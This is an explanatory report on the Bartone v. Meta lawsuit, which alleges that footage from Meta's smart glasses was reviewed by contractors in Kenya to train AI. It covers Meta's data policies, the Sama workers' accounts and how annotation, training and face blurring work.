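# The lawsuit accusing Meta of training AI on smart-glasses footage

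## The lawsuit, the glasses and the people suing

Bartone v. Meta Platforms is a lawsuit in the US federal court for the Northern District of California over the camera glasses that Meta sells under the Ray-Ban, Oakley and Meta names. Buyers and wearers accuse Meta of advertising the glasses as "designed for privacy" while sending recordings to workers in Kenya, who watched and labelled them to train Meta's artificial intelligence. On 31 August 2026 the plaintiffs widened the case to include people who never owned the glasses but say someone else's pair recorded them. Meta denies the accusations, and no court has ruled on whether they are true.

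The case is named after Gina Bartone of Monmouth County, New Jersey, who sued together with Mateo Canu of Los Angeles. The defendants are Meta Platforms, Inc., and Luxottica of America, Inc., a US subsidiary of EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear group that sells the glasses with Meta. Judge Edward M. Chen is hearing the case in San Francisco as No. 3:26-cv-01897-EMC. The number helps distinguish it from similar cases. Other law firms filed suits over the glasses in March, and more than 70 users filed a separate one in September, according to MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026).

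### The glasses

Meta AI glasses look much like ordinary spectacles or sunglasses but have a camera and microphones in the frame. According to *‘Feeding the beast’*, a Fortune article (Hong, 2026), wearers can take photos and video hands-free, translate, identify objects and landmarks, and ask the Meta AI assistant about whatever is in view. A capture light on the front comes on while the camera is recording.

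The case depends a good deal on the difference between taking a photo and asking the assistant a question. A photo or video that the wearer takes to keep is stored on the glasses and then on the wearer's phone. Asking the assistant about what the camera or microphones pick up sends images or sound to Meta. The plaintiffs' account of AI training is mainly about what wearers send through the assistant.

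Clarkson Law Firm's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the "March complaint" from here on, lists nine models of glasses. Six are Ray-Bans, in three frame styles and two generations. The others are the Oakley Meta HSTN, the Oakley Meta Vanguard and the Meta Ray-Ban Display, which has a small screen in one lens. Meta launched the Ray-Ban Meta line in 2023 at a US starting price of $299, and the Display in 2025 at $799.

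Sales figures come mostly from people suing Meta or writing about the suits. In Stearns v. Meta, one of the other March cases, the plaintiffs allege in their *Class Action Complaint* (2026) that Meta and Luxottica sold more than seven million pairs in 2025. In *Meta Lied About Its Smart Glasses Protecting User Privacy*, Tangermann writes more cautiously that Meta "may have sold" seven million. The Bartone plaintiffs, citing a Reuters article, say that sales tripled from 2024 to 2025. The number of pairs sold affects how much money is at stake, because the buyers say that each of them overpaid.

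### How the case grew

On 27 February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published an investigation in which workers at Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi, described reviewing intimate footage from the glasses. Bartone and Canu sued on 4 March.

They did so by filing a complaint, the document that opens a civil lawsuit. In it the plaintiffs set out what they say the defendant did, which laws they say this broke, and what they want the court to order. A complaint is one side's account and is not evidence. The March complaint opens with a standard warning that the plaintiffs make their allegations "upon information and belief" unless they expressly claim personal knowledge. That phrase means they have grounds to think something happened but did not witness it.

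On 26 March the Bartone plaintiffs replaced their complaint with a 180-page version that raised the number of named plaintiffs from two to 19. In July Judge Chen chose the lawyers who would lead the plaintiffs' side. The Daily Journal's *Chen taps Cotchett team to lead Meta AI glasses privacy class action* (2026) names them as Thomas Loeser, Ryan Clarkson and Tina Wolfson, from three different firms, and reports that the judge preferred their bid to a rival group's.

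The next version, the August complaint, added the bystanders. Hong dates it to 31 August, as does MLex's *In US privacy suit over Meta AI smart glasses, amended claims filed* (2026). Dupré (2026), in *Meta Hit With Sweeping New Claims*, wrote on 2 September that the amendment had come "yesterday", which would be 1 September, but MLex had already published its notice on 31 August. The defendants are still Meta and Luxottica. There are now "dozens" of plaintiffs, according to Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class*.

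The plaintiffs also broadened one of their central sentences. In March they wrote that no reasonable consumer would take Meta's privacy slogans to mean that strangers overseas could view "their most intimate moments" to train AI. In the August wording quoted by MLex, they changed what strangers could view to "everything the Glasses' AI sees and hears", including intimate moments. The new wording reads as an objection to the whole practice, while the earlier wording focused on its most embarrassing results.

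Fortune's article by Hong, published on 4 September, introduced many readers to the case. Hong explains further down that the case began in March, but the headline calls it a "new lawsuit", and the opening sentence places it "not long after" Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion in a child-safety settlement. A reader could easily think the suit was filed some weeks after that settlement and was perhaps encouraged by it. Bartone and Canu had already been suing for almost six months when the August complaint came, five days after the settlement.

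### The child-safety settlement

The settlement of 26 August ended a dispute between Meta and state governments over Facebook and Instagram. Attorneys general from 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories joined it, and 29 of those states were already on trial against Meta in Oakland in a case dating from 2023. Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, plus another $5 billion if other large social media companies accept comparable protections for young users. The Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026) gives the combined total, as did Hong (2026) in an earlier Fortune article on the settlement. The later "up to $18 billion" probably adds Meta's separate deal with Texas, which the state announced the same day as the settlement. The Texas Tribune (2026) put that deal at over $1 billion.

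Most of the reforms concern users under 18. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift. Meta must also silence notifications during school hours, hide like counts, remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, check ages more rigorously and pay for an independent auditor. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement the day it became public, according to the Kerr County Lead, a local Texas news outlet.

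The states' settlement with Meta doesn't decide anything about the glasses. The money goes to the states, and the product changes apply to Facebook and Instagram. The states alleged that Meta had designed those two platforms to hook children, had collected data from under-13s without their parents' consent, and had misled the public about the harm. In Bartone, private individuals are suing over what happened to recordings from the glasses and what Meta told people about that. Both cases accuse Meta of misleading consumers, and both are in the same federal district, though before different judges.

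### Buyers, wearers and bystanders

In a commentary on the case, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg asked whose privacy a company promises to protect when it sells glasses as "designed for privacy": the wearer's, the platform's or everyone else's. The plaintiffs now fall into three groups, and each group answers that question differently.

- **Buyers** allege that Meta's privacy advertising was false and left out the human review of footage, so that they paid more for the glasses than they otherwise would have.
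- **Wearers**, meaning people who used the glasses whether or not they bought them, allege that Meta intercepted and recorded their private moments and passed them to contractors abroad without their knowledge or consent.
- **Bystanders**, meaning people recorded by glasses that someone else was wearing or had left running, allege that Meta took their faces, bodies and voices into its AI systems without ever giving them a chance to refuse.

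One person can belong to more than one group. Bartone, for example, is both a buyer and a wearer. She says she bought her pair on Meta's website because she believed the privacy claims, and would have used it differently had she known who might see the images. Someone who was given the glasses is only a wearer, and did not pay the price that the buyers say was inflated.

Bystanders are in the most unusual position. In March the plaintiffs had already written that Meta compromised the privacy of "other members of the public", but they sued only on behalf of purchasers and users. Clarkson, whose firm filed that complaint, told Hong that the lawyers had since heard from many people who did not own the glasses and objected to being filmed. Meta can answer a wearer's claim by pointing to its privacy policy, but that defense is weaker against a bystander, who had no reason to read the policy for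 someone else's product.

The plaintiffs also anticipate the objection that a bystander might see the glasses and not mind. In a passage of the August complaint that Hong quotes, they argue that even a person who agrees to be recorded has not agreed to the "mass amalgamation of their data" that they say happens while the AI features are in use. By this argument, someone who agrees to appear in a friend's video has not agreed to let a stranger abroad inspect it or a company keep it for its AI.

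### Meta's answer

"We disagree with these allegations and will fight them," a Meta spokesperson told Hong. The spokesperson said that Meta "may review" data from people's use of its assistant in order to improve its products, that many other companies do the same, and that Meta filters the data to help remove identifying information.

This denies wrongdoing but does not dispute all of the plaintiffs' account. Meta had been more explicit in the spring, when its spokesperson said that "we sometimes use contractors to review this data" and that the privacy policy disclosed this, as Fortune (2026) reported on 27 March. Both sides therefore accept that people other than the wearer look at some of what the glasses send to Meta.

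The plaintiffs and Meta disagree about whether Meta disclosed this clearly enough, whether its filtering works, and how much material is involved. In one paragraph of the March complaint, the plaintiffs allege that recordings went abroad for review "each time users activated the device". In the next, they refer more narrowly to footage from the AI features. According to MediaPost's *Meta Sued For Using Smart Glasses To Collect X-Rated User Content*, Meta says photos and videos stay on the user's device unless the user chooses to share them with Meta or others.

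### What the court has to decide first

Bartone is still only a proposed class action, though news reports often call it a class action. In a class action, a few named people sue on behalf of a much larger group with similar claims. A judge must first certify the group, which requires finding, among other things, that its members have enough in common for one case to resolve their claims together. Judge Chen's July order decided which lawyers would lead the plaintiffs' side but did not certify the group.

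The size of the proposed class is also part of why the case is in federal court. The plaintiffs rely on the Class Action Fairness Act of 2005, which they say applies because the class has at least 100 members, more than $5 million is in dispute, and the two sides are not all citizens of the same state.

A defendant can try to end such a case early by filing a motion to dismiss, arguing that the plaintiffs would have no valid claim even if everything they allege were true. The judge hears no witnesses and, at this stage, accepts the factual allegations as true if they are specific enough to be plausible. If the judge denies the motion, the case continues, but the plaintiffs have not yet proved anything. A judge who grants the motion often lets the plaintiffs file a revised complaint.

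In a similar case, a federal judge in California dismissed a suit accusing Google of using its Gemini assistant to track private emails, chats and video calls. According to Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*, the plaintiffs had given too few specifics about what data Google accessed, but the judge allowed them to amend their complaint. The Bartone plaintiffs have a good deal of detail about the review process in general, from the workers' accounts in the Swedish newspapers, but less about their own recordings. Bartone makes her allegation that Meta sent her recordings to Sama "on information and belief".

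## Which recordings leave the glasses and which Meta says it may use

Gallery captures are photos and videos that a wearer takes to keep, and AI use means asking the assistant about what the glasses see or hear. *Bystander Privacy* (2025), a short paper by Meta, calls these two categories "Active Capture" and "AI Features".

Meta says it does not train its AI on gallery captures. It reserves the right to keep what the assistant receives, show it to contractors and use it to improve its models. If Meta follows those rules, the plaintiffs' broader allegation, that recordings went abroad at every activation, is wrong, but their narrower one about the AI features is close to what Meta admits. The broader allegation is stronger if gallery captures can reach the assistant without the wearer noticing.

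Most of the detail about where recordings go comes from Meta's policies, help pages and statements to reporters, and no court has tested it. Meta published some of this detail after the lawsuit began, so earlier buyers could not have relied on that part.

### Photos and videos for the gallery

A wearer presses a button on the frame to take a photo, or holds it down to start a video and presses it again to stop. Spoken commands such as "Hey Meta, take a photo" also work, according to Meta's *How to capture photos and videos with AI glasses*.

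The glasses first save a recording in their own memory. During import, the Meta AI app on the wearer's phone holds a temporary copy, saves the recording to the phone's photo app and removes it from the glasses, according to Meta's *How media storage works with AI glasses*.

In a Q&A published in July, Meta (2026) says who can see these files: "You, and only you — unless you choose to share them." It adds that wearers choose when to import them. But a Meta help page says that auto-import is on by default for iPhones and recent Android phones, and that it starts when the glasses are in their charging case or have their hinges closed. The files go only to the wearer's own phone, so the default does not break the promise about who can see them.

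Under the supplemental privacy policy for its hardware, Meta (2025) processes gallery captures when the wearer turns on cloud media, shares them with the assistant, or uploads them to a service such as Facebook or Instagram. The policy's US edition took effect on 21 October 2025 and was in force when Bartone and Canu sued.

Some features, such as sending a photo to a friend by voice, require an optional setting called cloud media. When it is on, Meta keeps the wearer's files on its servers for 30 days and then deletes them, according to Meta's *Learn more about cloud media on AI glasses*. Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* reports that Meta says it does not train AI on the content of users' photos and videos, whether or not cloud media is on.

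Meta gives a similar assurance in a privacy FAQ for shop staff, hosted by the eyewear chain Sunglass Hut. It says it does not develop its AI with photos and videos stored in the phone's gallery, including those taken by voice command. If the wearer shares a file with another product, including Meta AI, that product's policies apply. Meta's promises about photo privacy are much stronger than those about the assistant, and the FAQ tells staff to acknowledge customers' concerns honestly while "shifting the focus to photo privacy and the bystander LED".

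Under the supplemental policy, Meta collects metadata about every gallery capture, such as the date and time, whether the file is a photo or a video, and technical information about the camera.

### Questions to the assistant

A wearer activates the assistant by saying "Hey Meta" or holding a finger on the touchpad, according to a Meta help page. If the wearer asks about their surroundings, the glasses send a photo to Meta's servers and then play a spoken answer, according to Meta's instructions for the feature. Meta's *Privacy, built in every pair* states that the photo does not appear in the wearer's gallery.

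Engadget reports that Meta stores these photos. Under its supplemental policy, Meta may use images and voice recordings from the assistant to improve its products, "including the Meta AI service and the models that power it". Meta may also share a wearer's question or photo with the third parties described in its AI terms. Tom's Guide's *Meta sued over smart glasses privacy claims* reports that those terms explicitly permit human review.

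Meta has acknowledged that contractors review some of this material. Meta says on its privacy page that it automatically blurs faces and license plates in images from these questions. Annotators in Kenya say the blurring sometimes fails, according to The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards*.

Meta says that Luxottica, the other defendant, collects no photos or videos from people's use of the glasses, though the two companies exchange activation records, customer-service details and aggregated usage figures.

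A gallery photo can also become AI use if the wearer asks Meta AI about it just after taking it. Meta explains on another help page that a wearer can press the capture button and, within a few seconds, say "Hey Meta" to ask about the picture. Its example is a request for a funny caption for a photo of a dog chasing its tail. The wearer may not think of this as sharing, but in its July answers Meta mentions using Meta AI alongside sending a photo to friends and posting it on social media.

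### Live AI and autocapture

Live AI lets the wearer have a longer conversation with the assistant about whatever is in view. It begins when the wearer says "Hey Meta, start live AI", and for the rest of the session the wearer can speak without the wake phrase. The camera and microphone stay "continuously active", according to Meta's *How to use live AI on AI glasses*. The wearer can turn both off by pausing the session, or end it by voice or with a long touch on the touchpad. Meta offers the feature in English and is rolling it out in the US and Canada.

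Live AI matters to the lawsuit because a session can take in scenes that the wearer never chose to photograph. TechSpot's *Meta's smart glasses raise privacy alarms as data labelers review intimate recordings* reports that contractors in Nairobi studied hours of live AI footage. If so, they could have seen private scenes recorded this way.

Autocapture is harder to classify. The wearer starts a session by voice, and the glasses take a continuous series of low-resolution images, which Meta AI searches for moments worth keeping, such as a birthday cake or a soccer goal. When it recognizes one, the glasses record a video clip. Meta's *How to use autocapture on AI glasses* describes this process and tells wearers to turn on cloud media first.

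The finished clips are gallery captures, but the stream of small images looks much more like AI use. Meta says it does not train on users' photos and videos, but that assurance may or may not cover the stream. The version that relies on Meta AI is available only through an early-access program in the US and Canada, so it probably accounts for few of the recordings at issue.

### Voice recordings

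Meta has separate rules for sound, which apply whenever someone speaks to the assistant. If a wearer says "Hey Meta, take a photo", the picture is a gallery capture, but Meta records the spoken command.

Under Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), which took effect on 22 July 2025, a "voice interaction" includes any background sound during the exchange, such as another person talking. Meta stores recordings and transcripts by default for up to one year. Software and trained reviewers process them to improve Meta's products, and Meta changes the pitch of the recordings that reviewers hear. Wearers can delete recordings sooner in the app, and Meta says it then stops using them.

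The microphone can also stay on after the assistant answers, so that the wearer can ask a follow-up question without repeating the wake phrase. Meta calls this feature 'Respond without "Hey Meta"' and turns it on by default. If the wearer starts talking while the microphone is on, the glasses record and process the sound. Meta says the glasses will not react to speech they detect was not meant for them, but it does not say that they discard the recording.

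The glasses sometimes mistake ordinary speech for the wake phrase, which Meta calls a "false wake". Under the Meta voice notice, the company deletes these recordings within 90 days of detecting the error. If Meta's software never detects it, the ordinary limit of up to one year applies. Wearers can look for these recordings in the app's voice activity log, and Engadget warns that even people who rarely use the assistant will probably be surprised by how many recordings they find there.

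The voice notice contradicts a sentence on Meta's privacy page: "Recording only happens when the wearer deliberately activates it". The notice is the better guide because it is more detailed and Meta admits something unflattering in it.

### Five cases

The table applies Meta's stated rules to five situations, using the US version where countries differ.

| Case | Type | Where the recording goes | How long Meta keeps it | May Meta improve its AI with it? |
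|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photo taken with the button | Gallery capture | To the glasses, then the wearer's phone | Meta receives no copy by default; 30 days with cloud media on | No |
| A question about what the wearer sees | AI use | Photo and voice go to Meta | Voice and transcript: up to one year. Photo: no stated limit | Yes |
| A live AI session | AI use | Images and sound go to Meta during the session | Probably the same as for a question | Yes |
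| An accidental activation | AI use that the wearer did not intend | Sound goes to Meta; Meta does not say whether a photo could too | Up to 90 days after Meta detects the mistake; otherwise up to one year | Meta does not rule it out |
| A gallery video later shared with Meta AI | Gallery capture that becomes AI use | To the phone, then a copy to Meta | No stated limit | Yes |

### Whether wearers can refuse

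Whether wearers can refuse depends on the type of data, which explains most of the disagreement among published accounts about whether they opt in or have no choice. When Bartone and Canu sued in March 2026, a US wearer could decline to share extra data about how they used the device. The wearer could keep Meta from storing voice recordings only by not speaking to the assistant, and could keep images out of AI training only by not sharing them with the assistant.

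The confusion comes partly from the words "opt in", which Meta's supplemental policy applies to "Additional Data", such as how often someone uses the glasses and how well the glasses perform. Meta says on a help page that this choice "does not include the photos and videos captured by your glasses". A wearer who declined to share Additional Data during setup could easily believe they had also kept their images out of AI training, but that choice did not keep them out if the wearer later asked the assistant about what they saw.

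On 29 April 2025, Meta changed its rules for voice recordings, removing the option to refuse their storage, as Tom's Guide reports. US wearers can still delete recordings afterwards. *Meta Updates Smart Glasses Policy to Expand AI Data Collection* (PetaPixel, 2025) reports that Meta emailed owners that day to say it was turning on its AI features by default, including "Meta AI with camera". A new edition of Meta's supplemental policy (Meta, 2025) also took effect that day. The proposed class may therefore include people who used the glasses under both the old and new rules.

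European wearers have more choice over their voice recordings than US wearers. The Decoder, a German outlet, writes that Meta stores voice recordings for product improvement only with active consent, while Engadget says EU users can opt out and US users cannot. Both reports could be right for their own regions. Under the UK edition of the policy, effective 12 October 2026, wearers can turn off audio storage and keep using the assistant, though Meta still uses the text transcripts to improve its products. Under the Canadian edition of 29 June 2026, Meta stores both audio and transcripts by default, as it does in the US.

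None of these editions contains a setting that lets people ask about what they see while keeping the images out of training. This was already the case before April 2025. Dark Reading's *Meta's AI-Powered Ray-Bans Portend Privacy Issues* quotes an older Meta FAQ: "All photos processed with AI are stored and used to improve Meta products". PC Gamer's *Meta will use pictures and voice recorded* recounts that Meta also told TechCrunch it might improve its AI with images and videos that people in the US and Canada shared with the assistant. The April 2025 change made it easier to start using the camera with the assistant, because the feature was now on by default.

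Meta's general privacy policy now also lists people's interactions with the company's AI among the material for developing that AI, according to Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*.

On 27 May 2026, Meta began using people's interactions with the assistant in the EU to improve its AI, according to the shop FAQ. That was almost three months after Bartone and Canu sued over the American practice. Meta lists questions and chat messages as examples of interactions.

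A wearer who wants to keep images out of training can use the glasses as a plain camera, without using the assistant. Android Central's *I protect my privacy while using Meta smart glasses* suggests turning off the "Hey Meta" wake phrase to avoid triggering the assistant by accident. Whether continued use of the assistant counts as consent to everything in these policies is a separate legal question.

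### Glasses left on a table

Some reviewers said they had seen recordings from glasses left running in private spaces, according to eWeek's *Meta AI Glasses Footage Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments*. Under Meta's rules, idle glasses should not film anything, but they could still record and send something if the wearer had left a session running or a nearby voice activated the assistant.

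A live AI session is the most likely way for images to reach Meta. On its help page, Meta lists voice commands and touchpad gestures for pausing or stopping a session but does not mention taking off the glasses. Meta says a wearer can end an autocapture session by taking off the glasses and closing the hinges, so someone who puts them down with the hinges open may leave autocapture running.

An ordinary video would also keep recording until someone stopped it or it reached the maximum length in the settings. But it would be a gallery capture, which under Meta's rules a reviewer should never see unless the wearer later shared it with Meta, for example by asking the assistant about it. So if reviewers saw such footage and nobody had shared it, either it came from a feature like live AI or Meta did not follow its rules.

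The glasses can record sound by accident more easily than images. Someone in a conversation or on television might say something like "Hey Meta", and the glasses would then record what followed. If the next words resembled a question about the surroundings, the assistant might also take a photo. Meta does not describe that situation or say whether it would delete the photo along with the sound.

The glasses seem to have an optional setting that makes them pause when nobody is wearing them. In *Glasses not detecting I'm wearing them*, a post on Meta's user forum, GabrieleCancelli describes turning it on and then finding that the touchpad stopped working. One complaint is weak evidence of how well the setting works, but the post suggests that some owners have to turn it on themselves.

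### Gaps in Meta's documents

The largest gap is how long Meta keeps images that people send to the assistant. The one-year limit covers voice recordings and transcripts, and the 30-day limit covers cloud media. In a general disclosure about the glasses, Meta says it keeps "Product Data" for as long as necessary to provide its products, meet legal obligations or protect its own or others' interests. The file formats listed there include audio and text but not images, so even this loose rule may not apply to photos.

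Meta also doesn't make clear what it keeps from a live AI session. According to Engadget, the glasses "snap a photo" when someone uses live AI, and Meta's autocapture page compares live AI to autocapture, which takes a series of low-resolution images. But The Decoder reports that annotators told the Swedish newspapers they had watched video clips. The clips might be gallery videos that wearers had shared with Meta AI, or live AI might capture something closer to video than those descriptions suggest. Meta's internal records could settle this if the case gets far enough for the plaintiffs to demand them.

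Meta promises to stop using a voice recording once the wearer deletes it, but does not say what happens to a model already trained on it. The Decoder quotes Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the Austrian privacy group NOYB, as telling the Swedish newspapers that once material has gone into the models, "the user in practice loses control over how it is used".

The rules for live captions and translation also differ between countries. In the US edition of October 2025, Meta says the glasses and the app process the conversation. The later Canadian edition and the UK edition add that Meta's servers may also process it. In all three, Meta promises to delete the audio once the wearer has finished, but under the newer Canadian and UK wording, the other person's voice may leave the wearer's devices first.

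## How people label the footage and how labels train a model

Most of what the public knows about the people who label footage from the glasses comes from the February investigation by Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten. The workers' accounts are good evidence that strangers watched private footage, especially since Meta admits that contractors review some of what people share with the assistant. The accounts are much weaker evidence that Meta trained a model on any particular clip, because an annotator usually doesn't see how a label is later used.

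### The Swedish investigation

Naipanoi Lepapa, Ahmed Abdigadir and Julia Lindblom reported the story, according to Daring Fireball's *Low-Wage Contractors in Kenya See What Users See* (2026). They interviewed more than 30 employees of Sama, Meta's contractor in Nairobi. Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users’ intimate moments* reports that all of them spoke anonymously for fear of reprisals. The reporters met one man at a Nairobi hotel and wrote that he could lose everything if his employer found out.

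Fewer than 30 of these people were direct witnesses. Ars Technica (2026) notes that the group included "several" people who annotated video, images or speech for Meta's AI systems, and that some of the others had worked on different projects. The reporters could compare the workers' accounts with one another and with those of former Meta employees in the US, who said they had watched annotation for several Meta projects. They could not check a worker's description against the clip, because they did not get access to the material or to the area where the annotators work.

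The workers described people walking naked out of bathrooms, changing clothes, having sex and watching pornography while wearing the glasses. They could see bank cards in some clips. One worker said a man's glasses were left recording in a bedroom and later filmed a woman, apparently his wife, undressing. That account appears in a 30 April BBC News report republished by MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site.

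"I don't think they know, because if they knew they wouldn't be recording," one worker said of the people in the videos. The worker was guessing, and some people do film themselves having sex on purpose. The bedroom clip is better evidence of accidental recording, since apparently nobody was wearing the glasses when the woman was filmed.

An update to the assistant may also explain accidental pictures. Since the update, an ordinary question such as "what kind of plant is this?" has been enough to make the glasses take a picture. UploadVR points out that this made unintended pictures far more likely when the glasses mistakenly detect the wake phrase, and that live AI can also capture video clips. If so, a false wake can send Meta a picture of a room as well as an audio recording.

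Annotators also read transcripts of people's exchanges with the assistant to check whether it had answered correctly. They told the reporters that they came across conversations about crimes, protests and sex. "It is not just greetings, it can be very dark things as well," one said, as quoted by The Decoder.

The workers had signed extensive non-disclosure agreements. Sama had cameras throughout the office and banned personal phones. These measures made clips harder to leak, but also prevented the workers from documenting what they described. One told the reporters that annotators were not supposed to question the work: "If you start asking questions, you are gone."

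Former Meta employees told the reporters that sensitive data is not supposed to go into AI training and that software automatically blurs faces in the material for annotation. The annotators said the blurring sometimes fails, and one of the former employees agreed, saying this happens especially in difficult light.

In Sweden, the reporters also visited ten eyewear stores, where staff gave contradictory answers about what the glasses transmit. Many said that all data stayed in the app on the customer's phone. The reporters' tests showed that data left the phone, but they could not show whether a person ever looked at it.

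### Meta's replies

The reporters asked Meta where the annotators' images came from, whether private recordings from countries such as Sweden could end up abroad, how it audited subcontractors and how long it kept recordings. Meta took two months to reply. According to Help Net Security, a spokesperson in London then sent a statement that described how files move from the glasses to the phone and referred to Meta's AI terms and privacy policy, without directly answering the questions. Those documents mention human review but do not specify where it happens.

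Meta acknowledged the review by contractors after the investigation was published, and in April it gave the BBC a longer answer. A spokesperson said that photos and videos are private to users, while "humans review AI content to improve product performance", for which Meta gets "clear user consent". Meta's policies make the same distinction between gallery captures and AI use. The spokesperson's account would be consistent with much of what the workers described if the intimate clips had come from the assistant or from live AI. Meta did not explain how someone who left the glasses running in a bedroom had consented to that recording, or how anyone else in the room had.

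Fortune wrote in March that the footage came from users who "opt into data sharing for AI training purposes". That description is misleading for American wearers, because the optional sharing setting does not cover images sent to the assistant.

### What became of Sama and its workers

Meta said it paused its work with Sama in March while it looked into the workers' claims. On 16 April, less than two months after the investigation appeared, Sama announced that Meta was ending a major contract at Sama's Nairobi office and that 1,108 people would lose their jobs.

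Sama laid off 1,108 people in total. TechMoran's *Sama to Lay Off Over 1,100 Workers in Nairobi* quotes the company as saying that "a significant number" of them worked on the terminated Meta contract, while TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* says "most" did. Neither article gives the number who handled footage from the glasses, although Ars Technica's April 2026 headline, *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex*, can give the impression that all 1,108 had watched it and that Meta dismissed them.

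Meta told the BBC that it had ended the work because Sama did not meet its standards. Sama replied that it had consistently met them and had never been "notified of any failure to meet those standards". Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, who had spoken with workers on the glasses contract, believes that Meta wanted to stop them talking about human review. He told the BBC that the standards were "standards of secrecy". Meta had not addressed this allegation when the BBC published its report.

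The timing fits Wambalo's explanation, but also that of a company dropping a contractor after finding that it had mishandled sensitive material. Wambalo is also not neutral, because he is a petitioner in a separate case that former Facebook content moderators brought against Meta and Sama.

That case is part of a longer dispute over Sama's working conditions. Moderators in Nairobi described watching videos of murder and child abuse for hours without enough counselling, and they are seeking $1.6 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers*. Sama has said it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support. It stopped moderating content for Meta in 2023 and focused on labelling data for computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images.

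In November, Perrigo (2026) reported in TIME, in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, that Sama was winding down and liquidating its assets, according to a letter to its creditors. This could make it harder for the Bartone plaintiffs to obtain records of who labelled what, although Meta should have records of what it sent Sama.

Human review continued after Meta dropped Sama. Meta defended the practice in the present tense when it confirmed that the contract had ended. It has not said publicly which contractor does the work now.

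### Boxes, descriptions and checked answers

Suppose a wearer looks at a kitchen counter and asks, "Is this kettle switched on?" The glasses send Meta a photo and the question, and the assistant answers "yes". An annotator could do several jobs with this exchange.

One labeling job is to draw a rectangle around an object, such as a kettle, and choose the label "kettle" from a list. The annotation software stores the label with four numbers for the rectangle's left edge, top edge, width and height. Another job is to write a description, such as "a kettle and a red mug on a wooden counter". The annotator might also read the transcript, look at the photo and mark the assistant's answer right or wrong. eWeek describes this kind of checking in its account of Sama's work, and Help Net Security adds that some workers did quality assurance.

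Labels like these are useful in supervised training, in which a model learns from examples that come with the correct answer. The model receives the photo without the label and produces a probability for each possible object. The training software compares those probabilities with the annotator's choice and calculates a penalty, known as the loss. A common formula is

loss = −ln(p),

where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. If the model gave "kettle" a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.61. At 0.9 it would be only about 0.11.

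The software then calculates how a small change to each of the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, would affect the loss. It adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. After many repetitions with different photos, the model gets better at recognizing kettles in photos that no annotator has labelled. The model still works if the training photos are deleted, which is one reason it is difficult to remove someone's data from a trained model.

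The rectangle provides a second correction. Developers often measure how well two boxes match by dividing the area of their overlap by the total area they cover, a ratio called intersection over union. If the model's box and the annotator's are both 100 pixels square, but one is 20 pixels to the right of the other, they overlap by 8,000 square pixels and cover 12,000 in total. The ratio is about 0.67; a perfect match is 1.

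Training on written descriptions works similarly. The model predicts each word from the picture and the words before it, and the training software penalizes it for giving a low probability to the word the annotator wrote.

AI models can do some of the labeling. For SAM 3, a model that outlines objects in images and video, Meta built a "Data Engine" in which AI models propose outlines, and people and other AI models check and correct them. This reduces the work per image, but a person who corrects an outline still has to look at the picture. The Decoder mentions SAM 3 as an example of how annotation is changing, but doesn't say that Meta trained it on footage from the glasses.

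### Review, evaluation and training

News coverage of the glasses often uses "train" for almost anything a contractor does with the footage, which blurs differences that matter to the lawsuit.

| Activity | Does a person look at the footage? | Does the footage change the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Yes | Not by itself |
| Evaluation | Often, though software can score some answers | Not directly, but developers may act on the results |
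| Supervised training | Usually, to make or check the labels | Yes |
| Training on unlabelled footage | Not necessarily | Yes |

Evaluation measures how well a model works. If annotators find that the assistant answered 870 of 1,000 questions correctly, its accuracy is 87%. Developers might use the results to choose between two versions or to find which kinds of questions it tends to get wrong. They normally keep evaluation examples out of training, because a model can do well on examples it has memorized and still fail on new ones.

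An annotator who checks transcripts often cannot tell whether the work is for evaluation or training, because the task is the same either way. To evaluate the assistant, Meta could count the correct answers. To train it, Meta could use the correct answers as examples for the next version, or turn the right and wrong marks into a reward signal for reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely.

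A company can also train a model on unlabeled footage, for instance by hiding part of an image and having the model predict the missing part. It can do this with millions of images that no employee has opened. Stopping human review would therefore not necessarily stop training, and a contractor might watch a clip that is never used for training.

Annotation is usually a step towards improving a model. Fortune's March article obscured this by saying Meta sent footage to human workers "instead of its AI models". By September, Fortune (2026) was reporting the plaintiffs' allegation that images and audio from the AI features can go to Meta's servers for analysis and that Meta ultimately uses them to train its models, which is closer to the usual sequence.

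The workers' accounts support part of that sequence. Companies typically label objects to prepare data for supervised training, and Meta's policy lets it use what people share to improve the assistant's models. But the former Meta employees said that sensitive material was not supposed to go into training. If Meta followed that rule, a worker may have watched a sex scene that Meta later excluded from its training data. The person in the clip would still have reason to complain about who had seen it, but an allegation that Meta trained a model on that clip would be false.

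### How automatic blurring works and why it fails

Software that blurs faces automatically first has to find them. A detector scores each region of the picture that might contain a face, typically between 0 and 1. The software blurs the regions that score above a chosen threshold, often with a margin around them.

Lowering the threshold blurs more real faces, but also more things that are not faces, which in first-person video are often useful. In *RoboCap-10k* (2026), a dataset of people at work for training robots, a mistaken blur may cover the worker's hands or the object they are holding, which the robot needs to learn from. Anyone who wants good training data therefore has some reason to keep the threshold high, even though that leaves more real faces visible.

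RoboCap trained its own face detector on about 1,000 hours of its footage, in which people had marked the faces. In a test on 1,336 faces from other sessions, the detector found 87.7% of them when allowed an average of one mistaken blur every five frames, and 77.3% when allowed one every 20 frames. RetinaFace, an existing detector, found 29.8% at the more permissive setting.

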